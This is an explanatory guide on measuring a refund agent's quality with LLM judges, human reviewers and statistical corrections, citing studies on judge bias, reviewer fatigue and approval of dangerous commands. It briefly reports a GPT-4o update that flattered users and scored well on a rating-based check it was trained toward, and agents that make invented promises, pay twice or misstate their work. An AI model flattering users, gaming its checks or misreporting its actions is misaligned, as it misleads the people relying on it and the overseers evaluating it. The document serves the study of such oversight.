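Suppose the shop compares two versions of its agent. Agent is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and Length is the number of words in hundreds. The new version's replies are 100 words longer on average and score 0.5 points higher. If the regression estimates β₂ at 0.4, length accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points, and everything else about the new version accounts for the remaining 0.1 (β₁).

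Longer replies may really be better, so a large β₂ doesn't prove bias. A reply that explains the 30-day limit takes more words than one that just refuses, and customers would probably prefer it. The shop could have experts score the same replies, then run the regression on the judge's score minus the experts' score. If that difference still rises with length, the judge rewards length more than the experts do. The shop could also pad a reply with sentences that add no information and see whether its score rises. Neither regression works well if every new reply is longer than every old one, because the effects of length and version then can't be separated.

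The same method can test for same-family bias by adding a variable for whether the judge and agent come from the same family. This requires agents from at least two families, and expert scores, because one family's agents may simply be better. The evidence from agent traces is thin. It includes the low kappas for GPT-4.1 judging itself and a result from *iOSWorld*, in which a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more than a GPT judge did on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, but only 32 of those runs had human labels. Using a judge from a different family is an easy precaution if it performs equally well otherwise.

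### Tuning a judge on expert labels

Most of the tuning that jamesasher describes consists of rewriting the judge's prompt until its scores resemble those of experts. For the refund agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. Collect a varied sample of conversations, including late claims, angry customers, very short replies and borderline cases. Set some aside as a final test.
2. Have at least two experts score the conversations independently, and measure their agreement. If kappa is well below 0.6, discuss the disagreements and clarify the rubric.
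3. Run a first version of the judge on the conversations that aren't in the final test, and read every case where it disagrees with the experts.
4. Revise the prompt and repeat until the results stop improving.
5. Run the judge once on the final test, then leave its prompt alone.

The second step matters because a judge can't reliably match experts who don't agree on what they are looking for. The final test serves the same purpose as the held-out suite for changes to the agent. If the judge keeps marking polite refusals as failures, an engineer might add a rule that corrects its verdicts on the five refusals in the sample but passes every refusal after that, including wrong ones. jamesasher also recommends checking agreement separately for different kinds of conversation. If most conversations in the sample are short, a judge can have high overall agreement while consistently misjudging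 long ones.

Microsoft's *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems* suggests comparing the judge with expert labels on 50 to 100 interactions, and considers a kappa above 0.7 good. That many interactions are enough to find a badly written prompt but not to measure the judge's errors precisely. If 15 of 100 conversations are bad and the judge catches 10, its specificity is 67%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%. The shop would get a better estimate by including more bad conversations, but the sample's overall pass rate would then need a statistical correction to represent live traffic.

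### Testing a judge with deliberate damage

Bad conversations can be hard to find, so some teams create them to test their graders. Microsoft tests many of its Copilot Studio graders by generating good responses and damaging some of them in known ways. It then measures how often the grader catches the damage and how often it accepts an intact response. The shop could take a good kettle conversation and remove the identity check, change the refund from $45 to $54, or add a promise of a free toaster.

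This method is cheap and doesn't need an expert to label every case, but it assumes that the intact responses are good. Artificial faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Microsoft gives no results for its own graders, so the post is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence of the graders' quality.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a similar test on a simulated refund desk with written procedures much like the shop's. A script handled 100 cases correctly. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by adding one fault to a correct run and replaying it to keep the tool results realistic. In 200 of these, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the correct run. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check but refund the right amount and send the usual message.

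One judge, based on the small open model Qwen2.5 14B, was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Among faulty runs whose reply was the same as in the correct version, it flagged 34% to 76%, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions just as often, because the text it was given was identical.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model caught one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the model did not measurably improve the results.

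A third judge, based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the damaged runs but also flagged every correct one. A team that tested its judges only on damaged runs would have ranked this one first. Mohammadi corrects for this by subtracting the share of correct runs that a judge flags from the share of their damaged versions that it flags. The 8B judge scored about zero on that measure.

A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 correct runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of live conversations were faulty, a judge with that rate would be wrong about nearly half of the conversations it flagged. The two models are small and old by current standards, so a newer one might well catch the invented promises.

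### When a judge notices a fault and nothing happens

Even a capable judge is of little use if its rubric has no category for the problems it finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a Singapore coffee brand's deployed ordering agent through randomly generated test conversations. People read every transcript and compared their findings with the results of the automated quality gate. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

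The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But the rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the rubric at all, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule.

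The researchers sorted the notes by keyword, and not all of them were confirmed defects, so 114 is not a count of real faults. Still, a better model would not have fixed this gate. The shop could make the same mistake by giving its judge a rubric for tone and clarity but none for duplicate payments. A damaged-response test would reveal the problem if the shop ran it on the whole system, from conversation to alert, rather than on the judge alone.

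The faults in this study also tended to involve several turns. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that reads only the last reply for tone can't connect the allergy with the milk in the cart.

### Judges that look for evidence

Most LLM judges base their verdict on whatever text they receive, even if it lacks the tool results they need. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that do their own checks before deciding, for example by running code, searching for a document or inspecting a database. Running an ordinary judge several times and taking a vote doesn't count as such a check, because it adds no new evidence.

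In the kettle example, the judge could read the agent's promise of $45, look up the order in the payment ledger, and find two payments. It could also retrieve the current returns policy to check a claim about the 30-day limit. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others use the result of one check to choose the next. After finding two payments, for instance, the second kind might look for a refund that someone later cancelled.

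The benefits so far are uneven. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage, but those benchmarks mostly tested whether judges shared people's preferences, which seldom requires looking anything up. Extra steps also cost money and can introduce errors. If the judge looks up the wrong order, every later check may be wrong too.

The shop would have to give its judge read-only access, so that the judge could not issue refunds. The judge would also need records of when each payment happened, because if it checked a conversation the next morning, after a colleague had reversed the payment, it could wrongly conclude that the agent lied. A program can already compare the order with the ledger, so a judge with tools is most useful when it has to interpret the conversation first, for example to work out which of two kettles the customer meant.

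## What does human review add, and where does it fail?

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric, and their verdicts are the usual standard for checking an LLM judge. They also make mistakes. "Human in the loop" covers at least four jobs, which differ in the evidence they produce and the mistakes reviewers are likely to make.

| Job | Example at the shop | What it can measure |
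|---|---|---|
| Approving an action before it happens | A manager approves or rejects a $140 refund | How often people block a proposed action |
| Labelling traces afterwards | A reviewer marks 100 finished conversations pass or fail | The agent's pass rate, and an LLM judge's errors on the same conversations |
| Open-ended reading | A support specialist reads conversations and notes anything that seems wrong | Which kinds of fault exist |
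| Structured expert study | Several experts score the same conversations without conferring | How often qualified people agree, and how often they miss known errors |

One kind of human review can't replace another. The shop's manager sees only refunds above $100, about 40 of the day's 2,000 conversations, so the shop can't use a low rejection rate to judge the other 1,960. A specialist who picks out odd conversations will find more faults than by sampling at random, but can't use those conversations to estimate the pass rate.

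### How many teams rely on people

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described agents in production or pilot use. According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", and the paper reports 52% for LLM judges.

The survey doesn't support the word "primarily", because it didn't ask which method mattered most. It asked people to select any or all of the methods that gave them confidence in their system's output. Only 31 people answered this question, which was in an optional second part. Of those, 23 used some kind of human evaluation, 16 used LLM judges, and 12 used both.

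Even a random sample of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the researchers recruited these respondents largely through their own networks and events. The human category also combined expert review with citation checks, crowd ratings and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless repeats the stronger claim as a finding about all 86 systems.

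The interviews are more useful because they show why teams rely on human reviewers. Three-quarters of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Regulated industries have little public data to build one from, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Companies that tailor an agent to each client can't use the same test set for every client.

Feedback can also be slow. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Coding agents are an exception because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Pan and colleagues suggest that much of the work in customer support, human resources and compliance needs expertise that simple rules can't capture. The shop's payment ledger can show that a refund went through, but not whether the agent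 should have noticed that the customer was asking about a safety fault.

### What people notice that metrics miss

Human reviewers can sense problems that don't show up in metrics. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a flattering update to GPT-4o, a chat model rather than an agent, even though some testers were uneasy about it. The testers were experienced model designers, who talk to each new model before launch in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the update's tone and style.

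The company has since said that launching was the wrong decision. Its trial with users was an especially poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update's training had added a reward based on the same kind of rating, so the model would tend to score well on that part of the trial.

OpenAI now says it will block launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. That seems right, but one case can't show how reliable testers' unease is, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. A practical response to a tester's unease is to write more tests for whatever caused it. In this case, testing the update on 20 conversations in which a user proposes something unwise might have shown before launch whether the testers were right.

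Reviewers can look for such problems more systematically through open-ended reading. The *AI Evals* guide on hamel.dev, by two people who teach a course on the subject, recommends that someone who understands the users read at least 30 traces and write free-form notes on anything that seems wrong. It advises the team to group the notes into kinds of failure and write a rubric only after this reading, because reviewers checking items on a list can overlook problems that aren't on it.

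The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault. In one of the guide's examples, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because it has no way to fetch one. A judge with a rubric for accuracy and tone would pass that reply. Gulf Air's staff also found problems that the airline's test design had missed.

The guide suggests reading about 100 traces, and more if new kinds of failure keep appearing. A random sample of 100 traces has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 3% of conversations, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects 1%. Rarer faults may therefore remain undetected when the reader stops finding new kinds of failure.

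### Faults behind a plausible result

Reviewers spot visible failures much more easily than errors behind a convincing result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence.

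A double refund is one such silent defect. The agent's reply is correct, the customer says thank you, and the second payment is one line in a long trace.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In one task in the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

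In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three different summaries of the agent's work. They accepted 92% of the correct answers but handled only 52% of the incorrect ones properly. They handled 39% of incorrect answers properly with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, but it fits the participants' explanations. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

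In the third study, people using a redesigned display found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

These results give human reviewers a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 52%. If the same rates applied at the shop and 90% of conversations were good, the reviewers would report a pass rate of 87%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The reviewers would miss about half of the bad conversations, and about six in ten of the conversations they failed would be good.

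The shop's reviewers would probably do better than this because they would see the same few kinds of request every day. Seeing the payment ledger next to the conversation would also help them. hamel.dev recommends showing reviewers the outcome, such as a database update, and asking whether it happened, not whether the tool call succeeded.

For very long traces, the same guide suggests hiding tool results until the reviewer needs them and focusing on the first failure, because later errors often follow from it. Focusing on the first failure saves time but undercounts faults. If the refund agent skipped the identity check and then paid twice, the reviewer might record only the missing check.

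There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that the controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks. Reviewers at work may check more carefully than study participants because their employer's money is at stake, but a long queue of conversations may keep them from doing so.

### Approving one action after another

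*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and so need to supervise it while it runs. One way is to ask a person to approve each risky action, but this works badly when the requests are frequent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on human review. The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

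Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. Low stakes might explain why they caught so few bad commands, but not the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Real users of the product approve 97% of requests to run a command. That rate could be appropriate, since most commands are harmless, or it could equally come from people clicking without reading. It's impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone, so the shop shouldn't report its manager's approvals as evidence that the agent was correct.

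The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are probably easier to judge. This supports the shop's rule of asking a manager about 40 large refunds a day, and is a reason not to extend the rule to every order lookup. The request should also show the manager the information needed to decide, such as the delivery date, the result of the identity check and any earlier refund on the order.

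### Disagreement and shifting standards

The seven experts in Microsoft's study often gave different scores even though they all used the same rubrics. hamel.dev advises most small and medium-sized companies to avoid this problem by giving one domain expert the final say. This is quick and produces consistent labels, but the company can't tell which labels any competent person would give and which reflect the expert's taste. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which a company can't test with only one expert. The company could let one person decide and have a colleague label 50 of the same conversations without seeing the first set of labels.

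When two reviewers disagree, the hamel.dev guide recommends asking which part of the rubric caused it, adding a rule or an example, and relabelling the conversations affected by the change. It also recommends pass or fail over a five-point scale, because people use the middle scores to avoid making a decision.

Reviewers can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade a model's output, but grading the output changes their criteria. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw much the same thing with agents, as several participants changed what they wanted after seeing partial results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. When an aquarium's prices varied from day to day, three people noticed, and one wanted to use the average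 price, another the highest and the third the weekend price.

Drift in a reviewer's standards can make a new version of an agent look worse than the old one. Suppose a reviewer labels 100 conversations from the old version and then 100 from the new, and in 10 conversations from each batch the agent refuses a late refund without giving a reason. The reviewer passes these refusals in the first batch but decides by the second that they should fail. The new version scores 10 points lower, although the two are equally good. Shuffling the batches together before labelling would spread the effect of this change across both versions, and relabelling the earlier refusals by the new standard would remove it.

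The new standard may well be better. In an example from hamel.dev, a support agent passes refund requests to a person, as its policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating this process is for customers only after reading several of these conversations. The shop should therefore expect its rubric to change, and record which version each reviewer used.

### When reviewers see the machine's verdict first

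Showing reviewers an LLM judge's verdict may save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a similar arrangement with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled quotes from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided its label.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 answers against each set of human labels. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people had produced on their own and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save them any time.

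The second set of labels was unsuitable for grading the model because it was no longer independent of it. The labels weren't necessarily worse, since the task was subjective and some suggestions may have alerted people to a theme they had overlooked.

The same thing could happen when the shop checks its judge. Suppose 15 of 100 conversations are bad and the judge catches 10 of them, for a specificity of 67%. If reviewers see the judge's "pass" on the other five and accept it for four of them, they label only 11 conversations "bad". The judge caught 10 of those, so its measured specificity rises to 91% even though the judge hasn't improved.

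Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked at how well people correct a machine's mistakes. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen said that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors:

| Type of error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| A typing error, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
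| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. This suggests that the shop's reviewers will spot a $54 refund for a $45 kettle more reliably than a refund that breaks the returns policy.

A bonus of only £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy, and people who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes came from deferring to them.

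The design of the form did affect how often people rejected figures. When they had to type in the correct figure for each rejection, they rejected fewer. This meant fewer false alarms but also fewer errors caught, so accuracy barely changed, at 68% compared with 66%. The effect is a risk for teams that care more about missed faults than false alarms. If their form demands a written explanation for every fail but not for a pass, tired reviewers have a reason to pass.

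It is safest for reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the judge's. The process described on hamel.dev does this for the first 30 traces, then has an AI agent suggest further failures for the reviewer to accept or reject. This is a sensible way to find faults quickly, but the shop shouldn't use the resulting labels to measure its judge.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that tired reviewers tend to start agreeing with the model, and suggests planting wrong verdicts to test whether they are paying attention. The shop could give each reviewer a few conversations that contain a known double payment but are marked "pass".

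### Reading other people's conversations

Even the short conversation about the kettle contains an email address and an order number, and many agents handle more sensitive material. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams they interviewed had contracts that stop the model's supplier from training on users' data, including medical records. Such a contract doesn't specify which of the company's own staff may read a conversation.

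The manager who approves a refund has to see the real order. Someone labelling conversations a week later may not need the customer's name. hamel.dev lists four options for evaluating sensitive conversations, in order of preference:

1. Find real conversations that the team is allowed to read, for example from customers who agree to share them or from test users.
2. Work with experts who already have access, and design the product so that they check its output as part of their normal job.
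3. Remove or change the private details, and check the result, because redaction software can miss some.
4. Use invented conversations, which reveal little about how real users behave.

Customers who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, so the agent's pass rate on their conversations may not apply to all customers. Redaction can remove evidence that reviewers need. If the software replaces every order number with the same black bar, reviewers can't tell whether the agent refunded the right order. Replacing each number with a different made-up one, and using the same replacement throughout the conversation, would let them check.

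### What review costs

If each review takes six minutes, reviewing all of a company's 10,000 daily conversations would take 1,000 hours, or a full working day for 125 people. Reviewing a 1% sample would take 10 hours. Six minutes is probably not an overestimate. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, checking one answer took between 6.5 and 9 minutes on average, though this included thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

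If reviewers cost $30 an hour, full review would cost $30,000 a day and the sample $300. Having a second person review each conversation would double either cost. The sample would yield 100 labels a day. At a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points even if the reviewers made no mistakes, and halving that margin would take four times as many conversations.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy may need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 10,000 conversations a day and six minutes to review each one, that would be 392 hours of review a day compared with 296.

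Open-ended reading takes much less time than counting faults, because it only aims to find them. hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones each week. At six minutes per trace, that takes about 10 hours per cycle, plus one or two hours a week.

Some companies start with human grading and automate it later. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM judges. Descript's product team wrote the criteria, and people now check the judges periodically.

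## How can automated scores and human labels be combined?

Human reviewers can label a few hundred conversations, while an LLM judge can score every conversation but gets some wrong. A team can use the human labels to measure the judge's errors, then adjust the judge's scores on conversations that nobody read. The conversations labelled by both the reviewers and the judge form the calibration set. All the methods below treat the human verdict as the truth, so reviewers' mistakes carry over into the result.

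### How a judge's errors hide a change

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, so it passes 95% of good conversations but also 40% of bad ones. When 90% of the refund agent's conversations are good, the judge's pass rate is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5%, close to the true rate of 90%.

Then the agent gets worse, and only 80% of its conversations are good. The judge's pass rate is now 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%. The share of bad conversations has doubled, but the dashboard shows a fall of 5.5 points instead of 10.

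The judge looked accurate at first only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. In every 100 conversations, it wrongly failed 4.5 good ones and wrongly passed 4 bad ones. A team that checked the judge's average while the agent was doing well could easily conclude that the judge needed no correction.

When the true rate changes by one point, this judge's pass rate changes by only 0.55 points. This factor is called Youden's J and equals the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad conversations equally often, in which case the pass rate doesn't change with the true rate at all. If the shop set an alert at 85%, this judge's average score would not drop to that level until the true rate had fallen to about 82%.

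### Working back from the judge's score

The same arithmetic can run in reverse. The judge's observed pass rate consists of the good conversations it passes and the bad ones it passes:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

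true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 84%, the corrected rate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

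The formula can return impossible values. This judge would pass about 95% of conversations even if the agent were perfect, so a sample that happens to have a 97% pass rate gives an estimated true rate of 104%. Lee and colleagues limit their intervals to between 0% and 100%.

Published error rates may need converting before they go into the formula, which counts a pass as the positive result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit, counts a caught bad response as a true positive, as Microsoft's Copilot Studio team does. Under that convention, the shop's judge would have a true positive rate of 60%. If someone entered that as the sensitivity and 95% as the specificity, an observed pass rate of 84% would become 144%. That result is obviously wrong, but at an observed pass rate below 60% the same mistake would give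 a plausible wrong answer.

### Three ways to use 200 human labels

If the true rate is 80% and the shop has 200 human labels, the precision of its estimate depends on how it uses those labels.

| Method | Human labels | Further conversations scored by the judge | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's score with the formula | 100 conversations that people passed and 100 that they failed | 2,000 | ±7.7 points |
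| Ignore the judge | 200 random conversations | None | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 random conversations | 2,000 | ±4.5 points |

The formula does worst, even though it draws on 2,000 more conversations than the labels alone. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where:

- A is the chance variation in the judged conversations: 0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000 = 0.000067.
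- B comes from not knowing the specificity exactly: 0.20² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.000096.
- C comes from not knowing the sensitivity exactly: 0.80² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.000304.

The square root of the total is 0.0216. Dividing by 0.55 gives 0.0393, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±7.7 points. Scoring more conversations reduces only A, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±7.1. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels between good and bad conversations. For this judge, labeling about 130 good and 70 bad conversations instead of an even split would reduce the margin only to ±7.5.

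The formula's labels may also take more work to collect than it seems. If 20% of conversations are bad, reviewers have to read about 500 random ones to find 100 bad ones, and those 500 labels would give a margin of ±3.5 percentage points without any judge. The shop can't save time by taking its bad examples only from conversations the judge has already failed, because the judge would then seem to catch every bad conversation. The formula therefore makes most sense for a team that already has suitable labelled examples.

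Labelling 200 random conversations and ignoring the judge gives 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or ±5.5 points.

Prediction-powered inference starts from those same 200 labels and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled set + weight × (judge's pass rate on the further conversations − judge's pass rate on the labelled set)

Suppose people pass 77% of the 200 labelled conversations and the judge passes 81% of them. The judge passes 84% of the 2,000 further conversations, so the labelled set seems to contain slightly more bad conversations than usual. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 77% + 0.6 × (84% − 81%), or 78.8%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias the result, because it affects both of the judge's pass rates equally and the estimate uses only the difference between them.

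The weight determines how much to trust the judge. A weight of 0 ignores it, and the original version of the method uses a weight of 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the weight that makes the margin smallest:

weight = (share of all conversations that only the judge scored) × (covariance of human and judge verdicts) / (variance of judge verdicts)

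The covariance, which measures how much the two sets of verdicts vary together, is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.088. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. The judge alone scored 2,000 of the 2,200 conversations, so the best weight is 0.91 × 0.088 / 0.134, or about 0.60. That weight gives a margin of ±4.5 points, compared with ±5.0 for a weight of 1.

The method also works for measures other than a pass rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for the whole query, and tests it on a live product experiment.

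### When is a judge worth using?

In this example, adding the judge to 200 labels gives the same precision as about 297 labels without it. At six minutes per review, the judge saves reviewers roughly ten hours, but they still need to provide the 200 labels.

The saving depends on the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, which is 0.60 here. The judge reduces the variance of the estimate by about a third (0.36 × 0.91), which is the square of the correlation times the share of conversations that only the judge scored. Scoring a million more conversations with the judge would narrow the margin only from ±4.5 to ±4.4. Raising the judge's specificity from 60% to 90% would help much more, narrowing the margin to ±3.5, the same as 516 human labels would give without the judge.

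*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. The shop's judge agrees with people on 88% of conversations, which is more often than the agent succeeds, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to it, but it still saves only a third of the human labels.

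A judge has to be much better before the correction formula is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues compare the formula with using the same number of human labels on a random sample and ignoring the judge. When the true rate is 80%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs just over 89% on both for the formula to do better, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of conversations. When the true rate is 90%, it needs about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

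Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. They tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the correction formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are too wide to be much use. Uncorrected scores gave narrow intervals, but for some pairs of models these never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

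Prediction-powered inference may not help when labels are scarce, because the team has to estimate the weight from those same labels. According to *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025), it beats using the labels alone only if the correlation between human and judge exceeds a minimum. For data that follow a bell curve, the minimum is 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels, which gives 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. Pass-or-fail verdicts don't follow a bell curve, but their minimum follows a similar pattern, and the shop's correlation of 0.60 is easily high enough.

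Mani and colleagues also warn that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the shop can split its labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the shop wants to certify that fewer than 10% of conversations are bad, with at most a 5% risk of certifying an agent that doesn't meet that limit. If the failure rate were exactly 10%, the judge would fail 10.5% of conversations on average. The method of Feng and colleagues sets the certification threshold below 10.5% to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the shop's 2,000 judged conversations and 100 labels of each kind, the agent can be certified only if the judge fails at most 7.0% of conversations.

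An agent would need a true failure rate of about 3.6% to have an even chance of passing that test. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, an agent with a true rate of about 8% would have the same chance. If the shop ignored the judge and labelled 200 random conversations, the rate would be about 6.5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has less statistical power than prediction-powered inference, but it shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result, which helps a team choose a better judge.

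### When old labels stop working

The correction formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on live traffic as on the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference makes the stronger assumption that the labelled conversations are a random sample of the traffic the shop wants to measure. Both assumptions can fail when the traffic, the agent or the judge changes.

Suppose the shop labelled 200 random conversations in December, when 90% were good, and reuses those labels in January, when 80% are good. The judge's error rates haven't changed, so its pass rate falls from 89.5% to 84%. The correction formula correctly returns 80%. Prediction-powered inference, with the weight that was best in December, returns 0.90 + 0.48 × (0.84 − 0.895), or about 87%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, despite its wider intervals. If the shop keeps labelling new conversations,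 it can use prediction-powered inference and get the tighter interval.

The formula's advantage disappears if the mix of bad conversations also changes in January. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unclear replies but only 30% of late refunds that the agent should have refused. If December's bad conversations were split evenly between the two, the judge's specificity was 60%. If three-quarters of January's are late refunds, its specificity falls to 45%, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. It now passes 87% of conversations, and the formula, still using December's specificity, gives an estimate of 85.5% when the true rate is 80%.

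*PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", meaning that a fixed judge agrees with people less often because the stream of cases has changed. The formula would still work if the shop measured the judge's error rates for each kind of request, but each rate would then be estimated from fewer labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for working with few labels. It groups conversations by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates in each group, but allows only values that the labels make plausible. This introduces a small bias but reduces random variation. The method's estimates had up to 30% lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the best alternative tested. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, so a shop with 500 labels has less reason to accept the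 bias than one with 50.

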